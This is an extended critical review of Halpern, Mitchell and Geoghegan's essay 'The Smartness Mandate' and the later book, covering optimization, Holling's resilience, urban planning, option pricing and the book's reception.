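The mix works neatly because the dimples of the Ackley function line up with the axes. On another landscape it could land on a peak. Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan are therefore right to say only that engineers "presume" a method that does well on a benchmark will do well on similar real problems. Concorde has solved every problem in TSPLIB, a standard collection of test cases, but Vercesi and Buchanan still built maps that defeat it. They designed those maps to be pathological, though, so benchmarks may be a decent guide to ordinary problems.

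The essay illustrates the analogy between optimization and nature with a quotation from David B. Fogel, a consultant for a firm called Natural Selection, Inc., who wrote that "natural evolution is a population-based optimization process". The authors distrust the analogy because it presents commercial calculation as a continuation of natural processes. A rule that an algorithm finds for running a factory or a city then looks like a natural law, which it makes little sense to dispute. They add in a note that biologists' accounts of genes and evolution often started from ideas in economics, game theory and computer science. If so, evolution resembles optimization partly because biologists borrowed ideas from fields where people now cite biology for support.

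A simpler objection, which the essay doesn't make, is that a programmer decides what counts as height in step 2, while nobody sets a target for the evolution of wild animals. The choice of target is the political part.

Fogel also wrote that these methods can often outperform classical ones on difficult problems, which anyone can test without believing anything about nature. Fogel is the only person the essay quotes on the analogy with nature, so the essay can't show how much of the trust in optimization comes from that analogy.

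### Holling's distinction

Since the nineteenth century, engineers have used a "modulus of resilience" to measure how well wood or metal returns to its shape after a blow. "The Smartness Mandate" focuses on an almost opposite meaning of resilience, which it traces to the ecologist C. S. Holling's 1973 paper *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*.

Holling called a system stable if it returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. A resilient system can change under severe disturbance and so persist for longer. Fishery and forest managers wanted stability because it gave them a predictable harvest. Holling warned that taking the largest steady yield could alter a system so that it would collapse after "a chance and rare event" that it would once have absorbed.

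In a river where several kinds of salmon spawn at different times, a manager who wants the largest regular catch might favour the most productive kind and let the others dwindle. Catches would stay high until a warm spring killed that kind's eggs. Holling advised keeping options open, thinking about the whole region and preserving variety. This meant starting from "the recognition of our ignorance" and assuming that unexpected events would occur.

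The manager in this example was optimizing, since the largest sustainable catch is a maximum under a constraint. The varieties that looked like waste would have saved the fishery. The essay quotes Holling's warning about maximum yield, but never addresses how smartness can aim at resilience through optimization, which Holling blamed for destroying resilience.

The authors could give two replies. The first is that an engineer can optimize for survival, for example by scoring a power grid higher when it has spare capacity. But this requires a list of the shocks to prepare for, and Holling argued that nobody has one. The second, more promising reply is that smart systems keep re-optimizing as conditions change. A sensor that detects water in a tunnel is useful even if nobody predicted the flood, which explains why people who expect surprises would still buy sensors. But sensors can't reverse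 a permanent loss, such as the extinction of a kind of salmon.

### From ecosystems to "suboptimal" populations

Holling wrote about living things, but Halpern and colleagues argue that advocates of smartness made resilience a value for everything, which they could do because they had already stretched the idea of a population to cover preferences and candidate solutions as well as organisms. Holling wanted managers to allow for unexpected events, which advocates of smartness came to treat as the normal state of the world.

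Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan then argue, partly through a play on words, that resilience collapses "emergence", the appearance of something new, into "emergency", something new that threatens. Managers come to treat every change as a shock to absorb and every shock as a chance to build something. The system has to survive, even if individuals or groups within it don't. Some populations of data can therefore be "culled and sacrificed", and the resilience of the human species "may necessitate the sacrifice of 'suboptimal' populations".

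This is a sound warning about resilience. A forest can persist while many of its trees burn, and a city can recover from a flood while its poorest residents never return. Anyone who measures only the system will miss these losses. But the essay's wording shifts from data to people, even though it earlier distinguishes data populations from the people they come from. Discarding a bad route or a useless film category hurts nobody, and the essay gives no case of anyone sacrificing a human group for the sake of resilience.

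*Hopeful Resilience* (Halpern, 2017), an article published a few months earlier, comes closer. It describes Rajarhat New Town, a development near Kolkata that displaced some 30,000 people. Many of them moved to shanty towns and took work such as loading ships, which wore them out by their late thirties. These sacrifices are real, but Rajarhat never got the "smart city" status its backers wanted, and some of its buildings have no connection to the promised networks. Halpern attributes the evictions to compulsory purchase and the histories of caste, colonialism and capitalism, and property speculation would explain them without any theory of resilience.

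### New York before and after the storm

The essay's main example is New York. In 2010 the Museum of Modern Art and P.S.1 Contemporary Art Center held *Rising Currents*, a competition and exhibition in which architects designed for a city with higher sea levels. The museum wrote in its introduction that the recession had slowed construction, leaving much of the city's architectural talent "available to focus on innovation". According to the essay, New York adopted the slogan "Fix and Fortify" after Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012.

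Halpern and colleagues call the museum's text a "stunning statement" that turns unemployment and a coming disaster into an opportunity for speculation. They have a point about unemployment, since the text presents architects' lack of work as good news for design. But the text names only one hazard, sea-level rise, which scientists had forecast and which the architects were asked to plan for. It does not contain the principle that Halpern and colleagues also find in it, that planners must accept "future, unknowable shocks" of any form.

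The designs fit the essay's argument unevenly. Halpern describes a video for *New Aqueous City*, a design by the firm nArchitects, in which rising water opens up new property and farmland, and residents wait calmly on a roof for a helicopter. The video supports the charge of speculation better than the museum's text does. Kate Orff's *Oyster-tecture*, a proposal for oyster reefs as barriers for the Gowanus Canal in Brooklyn, later received $60 million. The reefs are meant to solve a particular problem, storm waves, and as Halpern describes them, they involve no sensors or data. The exhibition therefore provides evidence about resilience in architecture but little about smartness.

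"Fix and Fortify" is even weaker evidence. Fixing something returns it to its earlier state, which is closer to Holling's stability than to resilience. The essay says it is "difficult to imagine" a clearer statement than the museum's of how urban planners relate to crisis. Halpern had said nearly the same about the slogan in *Hopeful Resilience*. Both pieces quote the same museum text, so the second adds no independent support, and a museum doesn't speak for a city's planners.

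Halpern and colleagues then cite the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. In the usual reading, people can work out the odds of a risk, as an insurer does for house fires, but have no basis for doing so under uncertainty. Halpern and colleagues instead say that uncertainty has no "clearly defined endpoints or values", and they contrast nuclear war, which they call unthinkable but predictable, with the open-ended uncertainty of the present.

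By the usual definitions of risk and uncertainty, these examples are nearly backwards. There had never been a war between two nuclear powers, so there was no record from which to calculate the odds of one. Flooding in New York is closer to a risk, because people have measured the tides there for a long time. The contrast works only on the authors' own definition, since a nuclear war would at least have been a definite event. It does suit their account of finance, where traders pass on risks that no one has fully measured and profit before the outcome is known. The 2022 book calls this pattern derivation.

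The essay's general description of resilience, as permanent management without "guiding ideals of progress, change, or improvement", comes from an unpublished 2015 talk by Stephanie Wakefield and Bruce Braun. It doesn't fit the essay's first example, Sam Palmisano of IBM, who by the essay's own account promised a clean environment and "eternal economic growth".

### Why exposing unfairness is not enough

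The last pages are about what a critic can do. Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan admit that smart systems have real power to change things and a "deep appeal" as a way to manage a complex and fragile world. They add that none of them is eager to give up a phone or computer. They also think Holling's outlook, based on partial knowledge and uncertainty, still has a "weak messianic potential", a faint promise of better forms of knowledge and politics. They say he used it to criticize capitalist ideas of nature. That seems generous, since by their own account he wanted to know how best to manage salmon and timber.

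"The Smartness Mandate" closes by arguing that critics can't just expose the inequities that smart systems produce, because advocates of smartness already assume that the present version is faulty. Constant optimization needs "perpetual dissatisfaction with the present". Suppose a researcher shows that a city's adaptive traffic lights speed up journeys in rich districts and slow them down in poor ones. The supplier can agree and offer to put more sensors in the poor districts. Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan accept that people who promise a fairer next version are probably sincere.

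This seems right about criticism that asks for a better system. But if the new sensors shorten journeys in the poor districts, the researcher has achieved something, and residents may not mind that the supplier absorbed the complaint. The argument needs the further claim that such repairs don't address whether the city should have bought the lights at all, or who got to decide.

Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan say that smartness separates criticism from "conscious, collective, human reflection", because algorithms steer communities without anyone discussing it. Their remedy is to rethink zones, populations, optimization and resilience, along with the habit of treating the present as a demo, which is work for scholars. They don't say where the residents of a smart city would reflect collectively, or what power they would have to refuse the next version.

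## From essay to book, and how others have used the idea

Halpern and Mitchell did some of that rethinking, without Geoghegan, in their book *The Smartness Mandate*. Its copyright date is 2022, but Penguin Random House lists its release as 10 January 2023, and reviewers date it to 2023. In the acknowledgments they call the essay "an early version of our introduction", and they reuse most of its sentences. They add a prologue, four chapters of history and a coda about alternatives. They also replace one of the essay's four answers, making derivation the key operation of smartness and optimization a part of derivation.

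### A revised introduction

The book discusses populations before zones, which makes the argument easier to follow because data populations explain why zones are needed. It also renames the zone the "experimental zone", which emphasizes constant testing over exemption from national law. The new name suits Songdo better, since its builders tested a great deal but lacked the exemption they wanted for health data.

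Some claims are more cautious in the book. In the essay, Songdo's engineers admitted that "the system did not work", while in the book they admitted that "many parts of the system currently did not work". Both versions cite the same page of the same 2013 article, so the change seems to correct a summary rather than report new evidence. In the essay, data populations "cannot be" mapped directly back onto human populations, while in the book they "sometimes cannot be", which allows for companies that link results to individual accounts.

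By contrast, the book widens one claim by dropping the word "much" from the printed essay's description of IBM's vision as central to "much contemporary" design and engineering thinking. Halpern and Mitchell also repeat that Palmisano was not there to discuss the economy, and they still cut "consciously" from his sentence about decision-making.

### Derivation

A financial derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Suppose a German firm will receive a million dollars in a year, and a dollar is worth €0.90 today. For €20,000 the firm buys an option, the right but not the duty to sell its dollars at that rate. If the dollar falls to €0.75, the firm uses the option and gets €900,000 instead of €750,000. If the dollar rises to €1, the firm ignores the option and gets €1,000,000. The firm pays the €20,000 either way, but it is protected against a fall in the dollar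 without having to predict the exchange rate.

Halpern and Mitchell's example mistakenly describes a right to *buy* a currency as protection against a fall in its value, when such a right protects against a rise. The error doesn't affect their general idea that people can profit from an uncertain future without predicting it. They call this derivation and argue that smart systems treat their own failures in the same way.

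Their example of failure comes from Louise Amoore's *Data Derivatives* (2011), an article about British border-security software. The software checks a traveller's passport and visa, as well as when they bought the ticket, whether they paid in cash and which meal they chose. It compares these details with a norm that shifts as more people travel. It might flag a woman who pays cash the night before flying to a funeral. Officers would question her and let her go, perhaps too late for the funeral, and the false alarm would become data for refining the program.

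Halpern and Mitchell follow Amoore in arguing that this kind of automation lets people defer or evade responsibility for decisions. It clearly can, but Amoore's article opens with a software designer's remark about an "offline team" who "work out the best set of rules". So the rules are chosen by people whom an inquiry could question.

The book also partly solves a problem in the essay. Holling had blamed optimization for making fisheries fragile, yet the essay made optimization the route to resilience. Halpern and Mitchell now write that optimization and uncertainty are "not particularly good bedfellows", because optimization needs a problem with clear limits. They propose a division of labour. At Canadian Malartic, a gold mine in Quebec that Halpern visited, software optimizes within a boundary by timing the trucks and tracking their loads. Futures and options markets deal with what lies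 outside that boundary, such as the limited supply of ore.

This is a better account of how such a business works, but it doesn't answer Holling. A hedge pays the owner of a fishery when the salmon die, but it doesn't protect the salmon. Derivation can make an investor resilient while the thing invested in collapses, and the book would be stronger if it distinguished the resilience of one from that of the other.

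The concept is also very broad. Halpern and Mitchell find derivation wherever someone notices value in what others treat as noise or waste, links a large population through a platform, and extracts that value. Uber did this with empty car seats. Vanderbilt University's medical centre did it with blood left over from clinical tests, which it used to throw away and now uses for genetic research. These are good examples of reuse, but nobody at Vanderbilt was hedging, and no optimization had failed. The border program learns from mistakes, while the German firm pays for protection without learning anything. A concept that covers all of these can't explain much about any one of them. Halpern and Mitchell seem unsure how far to commit to it, since two later lists in the same introduction still give optimization as the fourth concept.

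### The price of noise

The main exhibit for derivation is a formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. It gives a fair price, C, for the right to buy a share at an agreed price on a set date:

C = S · N(d₁) − K · e^(−rT) · N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share's price today, K the agreed price, T the time left in years and r the interest rate on a safe loan. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. The last input, σ, is volatility, or how widely the share's returns vary over a year. If the share price and the agreed price are both $100, with one year to run and no interest, the option is worth $7.97 at 20 per cent volatility and $15.85 at 40 per cent.

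The formula does not take into account whether the company is likely to do well, and Halpern and Mitchell build on this. Buyers and sellers had found it hard to agree on a company's prospects, but now they only had to agree on how much its share price fluctuated. Computers could then calculate a price for this noise.

Halpern and Mitchell are right about that, but they get the reasoning behind the formula backwards. A dealer who sells an option can hold just enough of the shares that, over a short time, gains on one cancel losses on the other. The combination carries no risk, so it must earn the safe interest rate; otherwise someone could make a sure profit. The company's expected growth therefore drops out of the calculation. Black and Scholes thus *assumed* that correctly priced options leave no sure profits. Halpern and Mitchell quote this assumption and conclude that, since people do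 make money, options can't be correctly priced and noise is "the only source of arbitrage". Their evidence for Black's enthusiasm about noise is an article from 1986, thirteen years after the formula.

They also write that the volatility of one stock can be assessed only in relation to the average movement of all stocks. But σ in the formula is the volatility of a single share. Black's description of his own method, which they quote, starts from ten years of daily prices and makes only "some use" of changes in the volatility of stocks generally. The formula therefore doesn't work on a whole population the way Uber does, though the chapter's argument requires it to.

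### Where the ideas came from

The essay was vague about when smartness replaced Cold War rationality, but the book gives a chronology. In each chapter, tools from the 1940s and 1950s find a new use in the 1970s, spread in the 1980s and 1990s, and take their present form in the early 2000s, when sensors and computing power had advanced enough to support them. This makes the Cold War a source of smartness as well as its opposite, which is more believable than a complete break between the two.

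The chapter on populations is the most useful addition. Halpern and Mitchell distinguish three ways of thinking about a population. Thomas Malthus saw a mass that grows blindly until food runs short. Insurers divided it by age and occupation to price risk. In the twentieth century the biologist Ernst Mayr and the economist Friedrich Hayek described collections that adapt even though no member understands the whole. Mayr's species change because individuals differ, and Hayek's markets use prices to combine what scattered buyers and sellers know. Foucault's smallpox tables, which resemble the insurers' populations, sort people into fixed categories, while a learning system keeps changing the categories. This difference suggests a better contrast with Foucault than the essay's point about shopping data.

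Frank Rosenblatt, who cited Hayek, brought the idea into computing with the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learns by adjusting its connections. Halpern and Mitchell continue from the perceptron to Google's PageRank. The chapter on zones focuses on Nicholas Negroponte of MIT, whose "soft architecture" of the 1970s applied computer learning to the design of cities. The last chapter traces how Holling's concept of resilience spread from ecology to general management.

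These links vary in strength. The one between Rosenblatt and Hayek is solid, since Rosenblatt cited him. The book also claims that the management theorist Herbert Simon provided the "conceptual framework" for the Black–Scholes formula, but its evidence is little more than Black's early hope of working with Simon and a general likeness between their ideas. Simon thought people lack the information and computing power to decide perfectly, whereas the formula assumes that traders immediately eliminate any opportunity for a sure profit.

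The book also gives artificial intelligence a larger place. The essay presents it mainly as something Cold War planners imagined and demos and simulations replaced. Halpern and Mitchell keep that sentence in the book, but their new prologue calls artificial intelligence and machine learning "the bedrock of smartness". The two statements are consistent only if the first refers to machines that follow fixed rules and the second to machines that learn from data. The history of the perceptron supports this distinction, though the introduction never draws it.

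The prologue uses the first image of a black hole, from 2019, as its example. Radio telescopes around the world collected the signals, and teams used machine learning to help separate them from noise. One of those telescopes stands in Chile's Atacama Desert, near mines for the copper and lithium that smart devices need.

### The pandemic and the dispute with Klein

Halpern and Mitchell finished the book during the COVID-19 pandemic, which they treat as a case of smart government. Wuhan's lockdown used the old method of closing roads, but its reopening relied on a phone app that showed a green symbol to people who could move freely.

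Naomi Klein had written about the same months in a May 2020 article for *The Intercept*. According to Halpern and Mitchell, she noted that Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, had put former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt on a recovery commission and was working with the Gates Foundation on a "smarter education system". Technology companies had promoted this future for years, and the public had begun to resist it. Local opposition had forced Amazon to drop plans for a New York headquarters, and Google employees were refusing to build military surveillance tools. Klein thought the pandemic overrode these doubts, and called this a "Pandemic Shock Doctrine".

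Halpern and Mitchell accept the facts but say that Klein's concept of the shock doctrine "obscures more than it illuminates". They argue that shock assumes a stable norm and a sudden departure from it, whereas smartness assumes constant change and makes use of people's differences. Klein also traced the shock doctrine to experiments on individual minds, while smartness governs populations.

This describes a real difference between two techniques of government, but Klein's argument was about how companies got their way. A system that runs on constant change can still need a moment of panic to win a legislature's approval. Davin Heckman makes a similar point in a note to his 2023 review, *Orit Halpern and Robert Mitchell, The Smartness Mandate*. He thinks events have proved Klein right, and cites the many strategy documents in which organizations such as the World Economic Forum and the World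 Bank used the emergency to advance a "Fourth Industrial Revolution".

In February 2023 Halpern and Mitchell returned to the dispute in a blog post, *Rethinking Smartness*. They linked to Klein's article as an example of treating smartness as neoliberalism in disguise. They wrote that smartness and neoliberalism share some origins but have different histories, so smart technology could still serve "collective freedom". That may be true of what the technology could do, but it doesn't rebut Heckman's evidence about the pandemic, and on that narrower question Klein's argument is stronger.

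### What Halpern and Mitchell want instead

In the coda, Halpern and Mitchell propose a "biopolitical learning consensus". Its supporters would agree with advocates of smartness that human reason can't cope unaided and that some learning has to happen in computers, but would deny that any one group can define what counts as reason or learning. Halpern and Mitchell prefer populations to markets as a model for this, because a market registers a difference between people only if it affects a price. They also think smart systems resemble democracies, since both make decisions that can be revised.

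As evidence that data can help democracy, they say that critics of gerrymandering used algorithms to prove to the US Supreme Court that it had happened in North Carolina. If they mean *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the critics lost. The critics had thousands of computer-drawn maps to show how skewed the real one was, but the Court ruled five to four that federal judges could not decide such claims. The case shows that people can learn a great deal from data and still lack the power to act on it, a gap the essay also leaves at its end.

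The blog post is more favourable to smartness than the essay or the book, which both use the phrase "the tyranny of smartness". In the post, Halpern and Mitchell write that "it is hard to object to the basic idea of smartness", although some current implementations may be problematic. In 2017 they had warned that advocates defend smartness in this way, by blaming the present version and trusting the next. They could reply that they want to change what machines learn from, not just fix faults. Their examples include Suzanne Simard's research on networks among trees and Winona LaDuke and Deborah Cowen's work on Indigenous approaches to energy. They don't explain in the post or the coda how a city would run its traffic or clinics differently as a result.

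### Reviewers and later users

The reviewers admired the book's ambition but disagreed about whether it was readable. Evan Selinger (2023), in *It's Not What You Think*, called it "vertigo-inducing" and, after three readings, still wanted more concrete cases. The one example that worked for him was Hudson Yards, a New York development whose protections against floods and attacks serve only those who can afford to live there. His complaint is a little unfair to a book that also covers Uber, biobanks and a gold mine, and it applies more strongly to the essay, which gives Netflix a single sentence. The book's cases also need checking. It says the gold mine, Canadian Malartic, yields a gram of gold per ton of rock. At that rate, 700 million tons would yield more than 22 million ounces, but Halpern and Mitchell put the mine's lifetime output at 580,000.

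Selinger was also unsure how the authors want people to embrace learning that takes place "largely within computer systems". In the coda, those words describe what the smartness mandate demands, whereas the authors' own alternative is learning "at least partly" within computers. Selinger misread the passage, but a careful philosopher could do so because the wording of the two positions differs by only an adverb or two. Jussi Parikka, reviewing the book for *Leonardo*, was more favourable, calling it excellent and writing mostly about noise and option pricing. Parikka too found that the book doesn't always state its positions in the clearest terms. The essay has less of this problem because it criticizes smartness and recommends very little.

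Heckman thought the book lacked an account of what smartness is like to live with. Heckman mentions refugees whom immigration authorities track by phone, and homeless people shut out by shops that refuse cash. The objection also applies to the essay, because the stated aim of both texts is to show how smartness enters "everyday life", yet both mostly discuss planners, engineers and theorists. Halpern and Mitchell say in the introduction that theirs is only one possible history. This is a fair defence of their choice of thinkers, but it doesn't make up for the missing account of people who live with smartness.

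Heckman also doubted the hope expressed in the coda for measures other than price, such as page rankings or Wikipedia. Governments have steered people without prices before, Heckman argued, as Stalin's did with food, and could do so again with "social credit" scores. Replacing a price with an obscure algorithm wouldn't make power easier to see. The authors partly concede this, writing that the role of machines in democratic processes is unclear.

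Writers outside the reviews have used the idea more loosely. Heckman (2024) uses the book to reconsider an old dissertation on the smart house. Heckman writes that the dissertation's main failing was not foreseeing how quickly smartphones and platforms would make home automation practical. Applebee and Combe (2026), in *The Smartness Trap*, take little more than the phrase. They say that Halpern and Mitchell coined it in 2022, but it had appeared five years earlier in the title of the essay, which Geoghegan co-wrote. They replace zones, populations, derivation and resilience with four mechanisms of their own, including surveillance disguised as service. They also present the smartness mandate as the latest version of an old pattern of social control that includes the Church's monopoly on literacy. Halpern and Mitchell argue nearly the reverse, that smartness grew out of particular twentieth-century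 sciences and could have turned out differently.
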